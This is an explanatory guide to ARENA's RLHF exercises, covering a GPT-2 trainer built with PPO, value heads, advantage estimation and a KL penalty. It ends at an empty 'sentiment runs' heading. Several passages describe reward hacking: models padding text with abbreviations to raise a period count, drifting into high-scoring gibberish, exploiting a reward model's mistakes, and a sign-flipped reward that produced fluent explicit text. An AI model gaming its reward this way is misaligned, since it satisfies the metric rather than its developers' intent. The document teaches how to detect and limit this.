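# ARENA's RLHF exercises: fine-tuning GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty

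## What the exercises ask for and what a learner needs to know first

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a London bootcamp for people who want to work on AI safety. In its RLHF exercises, learners write their own program to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by reinforcement learning. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well on a reward learned from people's preferences. It was the central step in turning raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

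That program, the trainer, runs in a loop. GPT-2 continues a prompt many times, a function scores each continuation, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring continuations more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy of the original GPT-2, because otherwise it can drift into high-scoring gibberish. At the end of a run, the learner has a curve of average reward, a curve of distance from the original model, and text samples that clearly show the change. In *rlhf gpt2* (2025), a write-up of a project inspired by ARENA's course, the untuned model completed the prompt "This movie was really" with a mixture of praise and complaint. After training on a reward for negative sentiment, one version wrote, "This movie was really bad. The music was horrible."

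The code details here and later come from published write-ups by people who worked with the exercises, so the settings they report may not be ARENA's defaults. The fullest write-up is *PPO and RLHF*, a lesson from ARENA in 12 Weeks, a part-time course built on the official notebooks.

### Where the exercises sit in the bootcamp

ARENA runs for four to five weeks, in person, for about thirty people at a time. The venue is the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office in Shoreditch that also houses several AI safety organisations. On most days participants work in pairs through structured exercises, with teaching assistants in the room. The bootcamp ran twice in the first half of 2026, and the impact reports that ARENA published for the January intake and ARENA for the May intake give the same order of weeks:

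| Week | January intake | May intake |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals (optional) | 5–9 January | 25–29 May |
| Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | 12–16 January | 1–5 June |
| Reinforcement learning | 19–23 January | 8–12 June |
| Evaluations of language models | 26–30 January | 15–19 June |
| Capstone projects | 2–6 February | 22–26 June |

ARENA scheduled a ninth iteration for 5 October to 6 November 2026, again with an optional first week.

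The RLHF exercises come at the end of the reinforcement learning chapter. The impact reports don't give a day-by-day order, but ARENA in 12 Weeks uses ARENA's numbering and lists tabular methods as 2.1, PPO as 2.3 and RLHF as 2.4. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, the reinforcement learning unit of another AI safety course, follows the same order, with Q-learning and DQN between the introduction and PPO.

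Each topic on that path removes an obstacle to training a language model. Tabular methods store one number for every pair of state and action, which works for a small grid but not for text, where every possible string of words is a state. DQN (a deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates those numbers, then picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO trains the rule for choosing actions directly. Learners first apply it to CartPole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. By the time they reach GPT-2, they have written a PPO agent that works on a problem small enough to inspect.

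They also need the transformer week, because the RLHF trainer attaches a small extra network to the inside of GPT-2, and someone who has never looked at a transformer's internal activations will struggle to see where it goes or why. ARENA expects some skill in maths and coding, and sends out preparatory exercises on linear algebra and on PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks. The part-time course requires less preparation. ARENA in 12 Weeks' *How the course works* describes a reader who can write Python but has not studied machine learning, and who works in a group of two or three, without teaching assistants, on the free tier of Google Colab.

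### Full RLHF has three stages, and the exercises cover one

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the pipeline that introductions to RLHF usually start from. The OpenAI team called the resulting models InstructGPT.

First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations (examples of good responses), and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these examples on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. This step is ordinary supervised learning and uses no reward.

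Next came the reward model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so the data accumulate quickly. A separate network then learned to give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x, y)$, in such a way that the gap between two numbers predicts which response a labeller would choose:

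$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent.

In the last stage, policy optimisation, the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000 unlabelled ones. The reward model scored each answer, and PPO updated the model toward higher scores. A penalty at every token discouraged the model from moving away from the supervised model it started from, because a model optimised hard against an imperfect reward model ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

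ARENA's exercises cover only the policy optimisation stage of RLHF. Learners start with GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations, and use a fixed scoring function instead of a learned reward model. They don't collect human rankings, so the "human feedback" in the title refers to a part of the wider RLHF pipeline that the exercises leave out.

Using a period counter in place of a reward model trained on human preferences probably makes it easier to learn to write a trainer. The counter always gets the number of periods right, so if the reward doesn't rise, the learner can suspect the code or its settings rather than the scorer. But the learner gets no practice with the difficulty RLHF exists to handle, which is that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer and people disagree about which answers are good. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers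 agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. When they trained reward models on some labellers' preferences and tested them on others', the models predicted the preferred response in just under 70 per cent of cases.

The pipeline has also changed since 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats the InstructGPT recipe as a foundation. He describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, with much larger reinforcement learning phases and rewards that often come from checking whether an answer is correct. All of these recipes still optimise a policy against some reward, though no longer always with PPO.

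### What the exercise set contains

According to ARENA in 12 Weeks, the set has three sections. In Section 1, the core of the set, learners build a class named `RLHFTrainer` and run it first with a reward that counts the periods in each completion, then with a reward for sentiment. Section 2 introduces LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of added weights. Section 3 introduces GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO that compares several completions of the same prompt and needs no value estimates. The part-time course has learners stop after the period-count run. As an optional extra, it suggests two runs, one with the KL penalty and one without, keeping the prompts, random seed and all other settings the same.

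Counting periods is a deliberately silly goal that lets the learner verify the score by eye and see at once when the model has found a trick for raising it, such as writing abbreviations and version numbers.

The sentiment reward comes closer to real RLHF. *rlhf gpt2* used DistilBERT, a small language model already fine-tuned to classify IMDB film reviews, and set the reward to the probability it gave to the desired sentiment. This classifier is a neural network that learned from data, and text without the desired sentiment can still score highly. Lambert allows any classification model to serve as the reward model. But the classifier comes already trained, and it learned to sort reviews into positive and negative rather than to predict which of two GPT-2 outputs a person would prefer to read.

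For the May 2026 intake, ARENA expanded the same week to include reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer.

### Text generation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. An episode is one run of this from start to finish. It is not obvious at first what any of these words should mean for a language model. GPT-2 works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ARENA in 12 Weeks makes the translation by setting it beside CartPole:

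| | CartPole | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and speed of the cart, angle and angular speed of the pole | The prompt and the tokens generated so far |
| Action | Push left or push right | The next token |
| Episode | Runs until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or 500 steps pass | One completion |
| Reward | 1 for every step | One score for the whole completion |

The agent is the language model. Tokens in the prompt are part of the state but do not count as actions, since the model did not generate them. The environment only appends the chosen token to the text, whereas in CartPole the laws of motion determine what follows a push. CartPole has two possible actions, while GPT-2 has roughly 50,000, one for each token in its vocabulary. All episodes in *rlhf gpt2* have the same length because the code ignores the end-of-text token and keeps generating up to a set limit.

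The biggest practical difference is the reward. A CartPole agent that balances the pole for 500 steps gets 500 separate rewards, while a 50-token completion gets a single reward after the last token. A high score alone is not enough to determine which of the 50 token choices deserve the credit.

A learner who reads around the subject will meet two ways of handling a single score for a whole completion. Lambert treats the entire completion as one action with one reward, which theorists call a bandit problem. Ouyang and colleagues likewise describe their setup as a bandit environment, which presents a prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and stops. ARENA's exercises treat every token as an action and use a learned prediction to spread the final score back over the tokens. Both descriptions fit the same text and score, but they differ in whether credit goes to the completion as a whole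 or to individual tokens. The token-level view explains why the code needs the quantities that follow.

### Policy, value, advantage and KL divergence

A **policy** is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given state. GPT-2 is already a policy before RLHF training begins, because it predicts the next token by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Unlike a CartPole agent, which starts from random weights and has to learn everything, GPT-2 starts out fluent, so training can damage that fluency as well as improve the policy.

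The **value** of a state is the expected reward from that point on under the policy. In the exercises, a value head, which is a small network attached to the transformer, predicts this value at each token position. The **advantage** of an action is how much better the outcome is than the value head predicted. Suppose the reward counts periods and the value head, partway through a completion, predicts a final count of 2. If the prediction rises to 3 after the model produces its next token, that token has an advantage of 1, and training will make it more likely in that context. If the prediction falls instead, the token has a negative advantage, even if the completion goes on to score well.

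**KL divergence** measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it becomes large when the policy puts a lot of probability on tokens that the original model would almost never produce. The divergence of A from B generally differs from the divergence of B from A. The trainer multiplies the KL divergence by a number β, the KL coefficient, and subtracts the result, called the KL penalty, from the quantity the policy is trained to maximise.

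### Three policies in one training run

The code refers to three policies, all of which begin as the same GPT-2, and mixing them up is an easy mistake to make.

The **current policy** is the model in training. Its weights change with every update.

The **old policy** is the model being trained, as it was when it generated the latest batch of text. PPO reuses each batch for several updates, and the model differs from the old policy after the first one. PPO therefore compares each sampled token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. Once a favourable change in that probability passes a set limit, changing it further no longer improves the objective. When the trainer samples a new batch, the old policy is reset to the current model.

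The **reference model** is the original GPT-2, frozen for the whole run. At each generated position, the KL penalty compares the current policy with this model across the entire vocabulary, not just on the sampled token.

The trainer in *rlhf gpt2* needs only two networks in memory, one GPT-2 to train and one to keep frozen, because it stores the old policy's probabilities rather than the old policy itself.

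PPO's limit applies to each batch separately, so the model can still drift a long way over many batches. A rare token whose probability rose by a fifth in each of twenty batches would end up about 38 times as likely as at the start, without exceeding a limit of 20 per cent in any batch. The reference model is still needed because the KL penalty compares the model with this frozen GPT-2 and penalises the accumulated drift.

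## Writing the trainer: value head, advantages, PPO update and choice of libraries

Building the trainer starts with loading GPT-2 and its frozen reference copy. ARENA in 12 Weeks and the film-review project both use TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models. It names each intermediate result in a transformer's computation and lets the user attach a function (a hook) at any named point.

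### Attaching the value head

GPT-2 represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers ($d = 768$ in the smallest version), and each layer adds its output to that vector. After the last layer, the final layer norm rescales the vector, and a matrix turns it into one score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into next-token probabilities.

The value head turns the same rescaled vector into a single number. ARENA in 12 Weeks attaches it at the hook point `ln_final.hook_normalized` and builds it from two layers. The first expands $d$ numbers to $4d$ and sets the negative ones to zero, and the second reduces the $4d$ numbers to one. For the smallest GPT-2, the value head has about 2.4 million weights, roughly 2 per cent of the number in the model itself.

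A hook is enough because the value head uses the vector without changing it. The hook function passes the vector to the head, saves the result and returns nothing, so the vector reaches the final matrix unchanged. One pass through the model then gives both logits and values, and the learner doesn't have to edit GPT-2's code. The head still trains normally because PyTorch tracks its calculation along with everything else, so errors in the predicted values change the transformer's weights as well as the head's.

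The transformer and the value head need different learning rates. Large updates would damage GPT-2's fluency, but the head starts with random weights and needs larger updates to learn quickly. The film-review project started with a learning rate of 0.00001 for the transformer and 0.0001 for the head.

Until the value head has trained enough, its predictions are close to noise, and so are the advantages that depend on them. In *Lecture 4*, Lambert says early training can be chaotic as a result and gives two remedies. One is to start the value network from the reward model's weights, as the InstructGPT team did. The other is a warm-up, in which the value network trains for a while before the policy changes. A reward function that counts periods has no weights to copy, so a learner who wants more than a higher learning rate can only use the warm-up.

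### Lining up each output with the token it predicts

GPT-2's output at each position predicts the next token, so the probability of the token at position $j$ comes from the logits at position $j-1$. The value of the state in which the model chose that token also comes from position $j-1$.

ARENA in 12 Weeks uses a five-token text to show which of the model's outputs the trainer uses. Position 0 holds a beginning-of-text marker and position 1 holds the prompt, "Write". The model then generates "Hi", a period and an exclamation mark at positions 2, 3 and 4. The trainer uses the outputs at positions 1, 2 and 3, which predict these three tokens. It drops the output at position 0, which predicts a prompt token that the model did not generate, and the output at position 4, which predicts a token after the end of the text.

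An off-by-one error here is easy to make and hard to notice, because the code would look up the probability of "Hi" after "Hi", get a valid number, and keep training. Lambert considers silent mistakes like this harder to deal with than errors in the mathematics. He also lists leaving prompt tokens in the policy loss and attaching the reward to the end of the array when the completion stopped earlier.

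ARENA in 12 Weeks records each token's probability when sampling it, recomputes all the probabilities from the finished text, and checks that the two sets agree to about one part in 100,000. This test is easy to run and would almost certainly catch misaligned positions.

### One-step advantages

The reward function gives one score per completion, and the trainer has to turn it into one advantage per token. Write $s_t$ for the text before the $t$-th generated token, $V(s_t)$ for the head's prediction at that point, $R$ for the score and $T$ for the number of generated tokens. Then

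$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad A_T = R - V(s_T)$$

Each token gets the change in prediction that followed it, except the last, which gets the difference between the actual score and the last prediction. In the five-token example, the head predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and the completion scores 2.0:

| Generated token | Value before it | Next value, or final reward | Advantage |
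|---|---|---|---|
| Hi | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| ! | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The completion scored much higher than the value head predicted, and nearly all of the credit goes to the exclamation mark. If the reward counted periods, the credit went to the wrong token. The period has a negative advantage, so this update would make it slightly less likely.

The mistake is corrected only as the value head learns. The trainer also uses the third column of the table as the head's training targets, so the prediction after "Hi." moves from 0.4 towards 2.0. If the head fitted its targets exactly and the model then sampled the same completion again, which is unrealistic, the values would be 0.5, 0.4 and 2.0. The advantages would be −0.1, 1.6 and 0, so the period would now get the credit. After one more round, the credit would move back to "Hi".

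At that pace, it would take dozens of rollouts for a score to reach the start of a 50-token completion. The real head can be faster because it uses the same weights at every position and can learn general patterns, such as that text with several periods tends to score well. But in the first batches, before the head has learned anything, only the final token of each completion receives any real information about the reward.

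### Generalized advantage estimation

Learners will already have used a different method on CartPole. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from the one-step surprise

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and add up all the later surprises with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

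Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which for text is zero everywhere except at the last token, and the value after the last token counts as zero. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, though language-model training usually sets it to 1. The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how far credit travels back. With $\gamma = 1$, the same three tokens get these advantages:

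| Generated token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi | 0.3 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| . | −0.1 | 1.42 | 1.5 |
| ! | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Setting λ to 0 reproduces the one-step method. Setting it to 1 makes each token's advantage the final score minus the prediction made before that token. The period then gets substantial credit in the first batch, and so does "Hi", even though it didn't raise the score. Averaging over many completions eventually separates the useful tokens from those that happened to be nearby, but the estimates are noisy until then.

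Schulman and colleagues describe the choice of λ as a tradeoff between this noise and bias. An inaccurate value function biases the estimate whenever λ is below 1, and they consider bias the worse problem because more data reduces noise but doesn't remove bias. This counts against the one-step method at the start of an RLHF run, when the value head's predictions are least accurate. But the one-step method takes only a few lines of code, and a learner can check the result by subtraction.

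The learner behind the film-review project tried GAE and abandoned it. In two runs the value loss exploded, and the model was producing nonsense by about phase 60 of 200. The learner's explanation was that GAE suits dense rewards and longer sequences. But those runs also copied the final reward onto every token instead of leaving the earlier ones at zero. On a 50-token completion with a score of 1, the rewards then add up to 50, so the value head has to predict a target far larger than the score. These runs are therefore not evidence against GAE, and the learner listed a retest with zeros at the earlier steps as future work. Lambert's GAE code puts the score on the last token only, as most RLHF implementations do.

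### The clipped objective, the value loss and the entropy bonus

With an advantage for every token, the trainer can update the policy. For each sampled token it computes the ratio of the current probability to the old one,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the token and $\theta$ stands for the weights in training. In code this is the exponential of a difference between two log probabilities. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, then maximises the average of

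$$L^{\text{clip}}_t = \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \bar\rho_t A_t\big)$$

Here $\bar\rho_t$ is the ratio $\rho_t$ clipped to the range $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$. A common choice for $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

The exclamation mark has a one-step advantage of 1.6. If the model gave it a probability of 0.10 at sampling and a few updates have raised that to 0.15, the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term is then 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.6 = 1.92. The objective takes the smaller value, 1.92. It would still be 1.92 at a ratio of 3, so this token no longer contributes any gradient to the objective.

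Taking the minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If the period, with an advantage of −0.1, had also reached a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped term would be −0.15 and the clipped term −0.12. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down. A clipped token's probability can still move further, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens affect it too.

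Schulman and colleagues compared training with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping, it was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mostly because of a very low score on one task. They also tried replacing the clip with a penalty on KL divergence from the old policy, which reached 0.74 at best. The policies were networks with two small layers, so the exact ranking may not carry over to GPT-2, but the case for some limit on repeated updates is strong.

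The film-review code also rescales the advantages by subtracting the minibatch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps the size of the updates steady from one batch to the next, but it can change an advantage's sign. If 0.3, −0.1 and 1.6 were the only advantages in the minibatch, their mean would be 0.6 and they would become about −0.34, −0.79 and 1.12, so "Hi" would go from mildly encouraged to mildly discouraged. This is the first thing to check when a token with a positive raw advantage becomes less likely.

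Two more terms complete PPO's objective:

$$J = L^{\text{clip}} - c_1\big(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2 + c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s_t)$$

The squared error trains the value head towards its targets. The last term is the entropy bonus, where

$$S = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

is zero when one token has all the probability and about 10.8 when GPT-2's whole vocabulary is equally likely. Rewarding entropy slows the policy's collapse onto a few favourite tokens. The film-review project started with $c_1 = 0.15$ and $c_2 = 0.002$. The trainer subtracts the KL penalty from the same total.

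The value coefficient $c_1$ matters more here than on CartPole, where the policy and the value function can be separate networks. In the RLHF trainer they share a transformer, so if $c_1$ is large, errors in the value predictions can cause large changes to the weights that produce the text.

It is also easy to get the sign wrong, because the PPO objective should be maximised and PyTorch's optimisers minimise by default. The film-review code sets its optimiser to maximise, while Lambert puts a minus sign in front of the policy term. Doing both trains the model to get the lowest score it can.

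### Rollout phase and learning phase

The rest of the trainer is a loop with two phases. The rollout phase collects data and computes no gradients:

1. The current model samples a batch of completions.
2. The model runs once over the finished texts to produce values and the log probabilities of the sampled tokens. The reference model runs over the same texts to produce its own logits.
3. The reward function scores the texts, and the code computes advantages and value targets.

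In the learning phase, the trainer shuffles the batch, splits it into minibatches, and updates the weights after each one. It usually goes through the batch more than once, and Lambert says two to six passes are typical. Then it discards the batch and samples a new one.

The code stores the token IDs, old log probabilities, advantages, value targets and reference logits, all of which stay fixed during the learning phase. For each minibatch, it recomputes the current logits and values, then uses the logits to compute the current log probabilities and entropy.

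Mixing up the two groups causes another silent bug. If the trainer uses stored log probabilities where it should use fresh ones, every ratio stays at 1 and clipping never happens. This is easy to check for, because the ratios should all equal 1 on the first minibatch after a rollout, when the policy has not changed yet, and should spread out after that. With a single pass and no minibatches, the ratios would always equal 1, and PPO would reduce to a plain policy gradient method.

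Most of the stored data is small, but the reference logits are not. For 32 completions of 50 tokens, with 50,257 vocabulary entries at each position and four bytes per number, they take

$$32 \times 50 \times 50{,}257 \times 4 \approx 320 \text{ million bytes}$$

or about 320 MB. The weights of the smallest GPT-2 take about 500 MB at the same precision. The old log probabilities for the same batch need only 6.4 kilobytes, because PPO's ratio uses one number per token where the KL penalty uses 50,257. Lambert's version stores only the reference model's log probability for each sampled token and estimates the divergence from those, which saves nearly all of that memory but gives a noisier number. A learner who runs out of memory on a free GPU can also shorten the completions, sample fewer of them, or rerun the reference model for each minibatch.

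### Writing it by hand or calling a library

ARENA has tried teaching RLHF through existing libraries. *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's report on the 2023 cohort, found that participants who had come to learn about RLHF or large-scale training felt they had learned a little but wanted a deeper understanding. They would have preferred to work from first principles, because the libraries hid details they needed to see. The reinforcement learning chapter got a median score of 6 out of 10 for well-structured material, compared with 9 for the transformer chapter.

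The organisers decided to have learners implement more from scratch, and the `RLHFTrainer` class in the current exercises fits that plan. The evidence for the decision is weak, because only about sixteen people answered the survey, the score covers the whole chapter and not RLHF alone, and O'Rourke and McDougall also blamed the lower ratings on material that had been tested less with users. The complaint still makes sense, because a run can train smoothly towards the wrong thing. Someone who has only called a library's training function has never had to decide which position a value comes from or which log probabilities to store, and so has little basis for finding the mistake.

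The obvious library to use instead is Hugging Face's TRL. An older version of its PPO trainer took a transformer with a value head attached, much like the one learners build. *PPO Trainer* documents the current version, which expects the reward model and the value model to be separate neural networks. A reward function that counts periods is an ordinary function, so a learner would have to wrap it as a model before the trainer could use it. The defaults include GAE with λ at 0.95, a clip range of 0.2 and four passes over each batch.

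Hugging Face showed that the library works by using it to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries won 64.7 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, up from 33.0 per cent before PPO. A learner's first trainer has no such benchmark, so a researcher who needs a trained model more than an understanding of PPO has good reason to start from tested code.

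But PPO is no longer a safe long-term choice within TRL. The library reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) lists GRPO and RLOO, two reinforcement learning methods that need no value network, among its stable trainers, but not PPO. PPO is in the experimental module, and Hugging Face warns that anything there may change or disappear in any release, so exercises built on it could break between cohorts.

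A hand-written trainer still depends on TransformerLens, which is changing too. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, added a new way to load models, `TransformerBridge`, which wraps Hugging Face's own implementation of a model instead of reimplementing it as the old `HookedTransformer` class did. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) promises to keep the old class working throughout the 3.x releases and plans to remove it in the next major version.

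Moving this trainer to `TransformerBridge` should require only small changes. The TransformerLens migration guide lists `to_tokens`, `generate` and `run_with_hooks` as unchanged, and old hook names still work as aliases. The loading call changes from `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")` to `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")`.

The old class adjusted the weights on loading, for example by folding the layer norm's learned scale into the matrix that follows it, whereas the bridge leaves them as they are. The adjustment does not affect GPT-2's next-token probabilities, but it changes the activations the value head reads. A new head can learn from either version. Anyone loading a head trained under the old class, or trying to reproduce an earlier run closely, should first call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which restores the old processing.

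## Setting the KL penalty, running the training and reading the results

The trainer can already raise a reward, and the KL penalty limits how far GPT-2 moves from the original model during training. Nobody can know the right coefficient β in advance, so a learner has to choose a value, run the training, and judge from the logs and the generated text whether it worked.

### The formula and a worked case

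At each generated position, with $s$ standing for the text so far, the trainer compares two distributions over the next token:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi_\theta(x \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)}$$

The sum covers all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The trainer averages the result over positions and completions, then subtracts it from the PPO objective $J$:

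$$J_{\text{RLHF}} = J - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

ARENA in 12 Weeks works through a vocabulary of two tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.8 and 0.2:

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.2} = -0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.193. ARENA in 12 Weeks calls the version above forward KL, while most of the literature calls it reverse KL, so it is safer to go by the formula, with the policy first.

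This sum is never negative. On the first minibatch of a run it should be zero, because the policy and the reference model are still identical, so any other value there suggests a bug.

### The policy that the objective aims for

For a given reward and β, it is possible to write down the policy that would score best. Let $y$ be a whole completion and $r(y)$ its reward. The quantity to maximise is

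$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Dividing $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ by its total $Z$ turns it into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference". It is the original model with every completion's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

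In the two-token case, suppose the first token earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1:

| β | Ideal probability of the second token | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Always choosing the second token would raise the average reward by 0.8 but cost 1.61 nats, which isn't worth it at β = 1.

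β only has meaning relative to the size of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This matters for the period count, which has no small upper limit. At β = 1, ten periods multiply a completion's probability by about 3,000 times as much as two periods do. Unless GPT-2 originally considered the ten-period text at least 3,000 times less likely, the ideal policy prefers it.

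### In the loss or in the reward

The exercises put the penalty in the loss, so gradients flow through the KL formula itself. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, put it in the reward. Their OpenAI team ran PPO on GPT-2 with the penalty already taken off each score:

$$r_{\text{net}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta\,\ell(x, y), \qquad \ell(x, y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

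Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\ell$ is the log-ratio. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so the penalty can be applied to each token separately, while the score is added at the end of the response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement.

The log-ratio uses only the sampled token. In the two-token case, it is −0.470 if the model samples the first token and 0.916 if it samples the second. The average is again 0.223, but a single sample is noisy and can be negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

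Moving the penalty into the reward also changes the advantages. The one-step formula was based on zero reward at every token before the last, so it now needs an extra term, $r_t = -\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, at each token. The value head then learns to predict the score minus the remaining penalties.

That has an advantage over the loss version. Choosing a token affects the divergence at its own position and also the text that follows, where the two models may disagree more. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a per-token loss omits the second effect, even when it sums over the whole vocabulary as the exercises do, so it gives only part of the gradient for the divergence between whole completions.

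The difference may not matter much for a short GPT-2 run. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems and kept it close to its starting point, two sampled estimates gave similar tradeoffs between reward and KL. The results differed more when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the two models' distributions start far apart.

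Replacing the full sum with the sampled log-ratio saves memory because the reference logits don't have to be stored, but the penalty stops working if the log-ratio stays in the loss. Its gradient is the gradient of $\log\pi$ for the sampled token, which averages to zero over samples from the policy, so the term adds noise to training without pulling the policy toward the reference model.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It also tested a less noisy estimate, $q - 1 - \log q$ with $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which is never negative. In the two-token case, this estimate is either 0.130 or 0.316, again averaging 0.223.

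| Estimate | Placed in the reward | Placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Stable, best accuracy | Often unstable |
| $q - 1 - \log q$ | Partial or complete collapse | Stable, lower accuracy |

For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, putting the log-ratio in the reward gave relative gains over the other stable option of about 6 per cent on maths tests and 19 per cent on science questions outside the training material. Shah and colleagues didn't test the full vocabulary sum, so these results don't show that the exercises use the wrong placement. But they do give anyone changing the code a clear rule, which is to put a sampled log-ratio in the reward.

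### The period-count run, with and without the penalty

According to ARENA in 12 Weeks, a model trained without the penalty fills its text with abbreviations, decimals and sentence fragments. With the penalty, it can raise the period count and still write like GPT-2. The lesson gives no reward or KL figures for either run, so learners have no target curve and can only compare their own two runs.

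Even with every other setting the same, the shared random seed makes only the first batch identical, because the two models differ after the first update. Running each version with several seeds would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

The penalised run will usually end with the lower count, as expected. Comparing samples from the two runs at the same count is more informative. If the penalised text reads better there, the penalty has done more than slow the training down. The unpenalised run still needs its reference model for this comparison, so that the learner can log KL even though β is zero.

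### What to log

| Quantity | What it measures | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | Average score before any rescaling | Flat while KL keeps rising |
| KL | Distance from the reference model, before multiplying by β | Above zero on the first minibatch, or a sudden jump |
| Entropy | How widely the policy spreads its probability | A steep fall |
| Clip fraction | Share of sampled tokens with a ratio outside PPO's limits | High throughout, which suggests updates that are too large |
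| Reference log-probability | How likely the original GPT-2 finds the new text | A steep fall, which often means gibberish |
| Sample text | What the model actually writes | Repetition, fragments, the same few words |

The raw reward has to be measured before normalisation, because normalised rewards average zero in every batch however well the model is doing. Lambert says a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. But a rising KL can be healthy. He shows a run with β = 0 in which the reward climbs while KL rises and then fluctuates.

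The reference log-probability is easy to misread as a measure of quality. In the film-review project's abandoned GAE runs, two samples of incoherent text had log-probabilities of −258 and −216, while a sample repeating "good to good one good" had about −110. The repetitive sample was just as useless, but GPT-2 assigns fairly high probability to repetition once it has started.

The numbers are no substitute for reading the samples. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward but still kept the model close to natural language. They had told their labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English, while the team slept. Anyone reading a few samples would have noticed at once.

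### The sentiment runs

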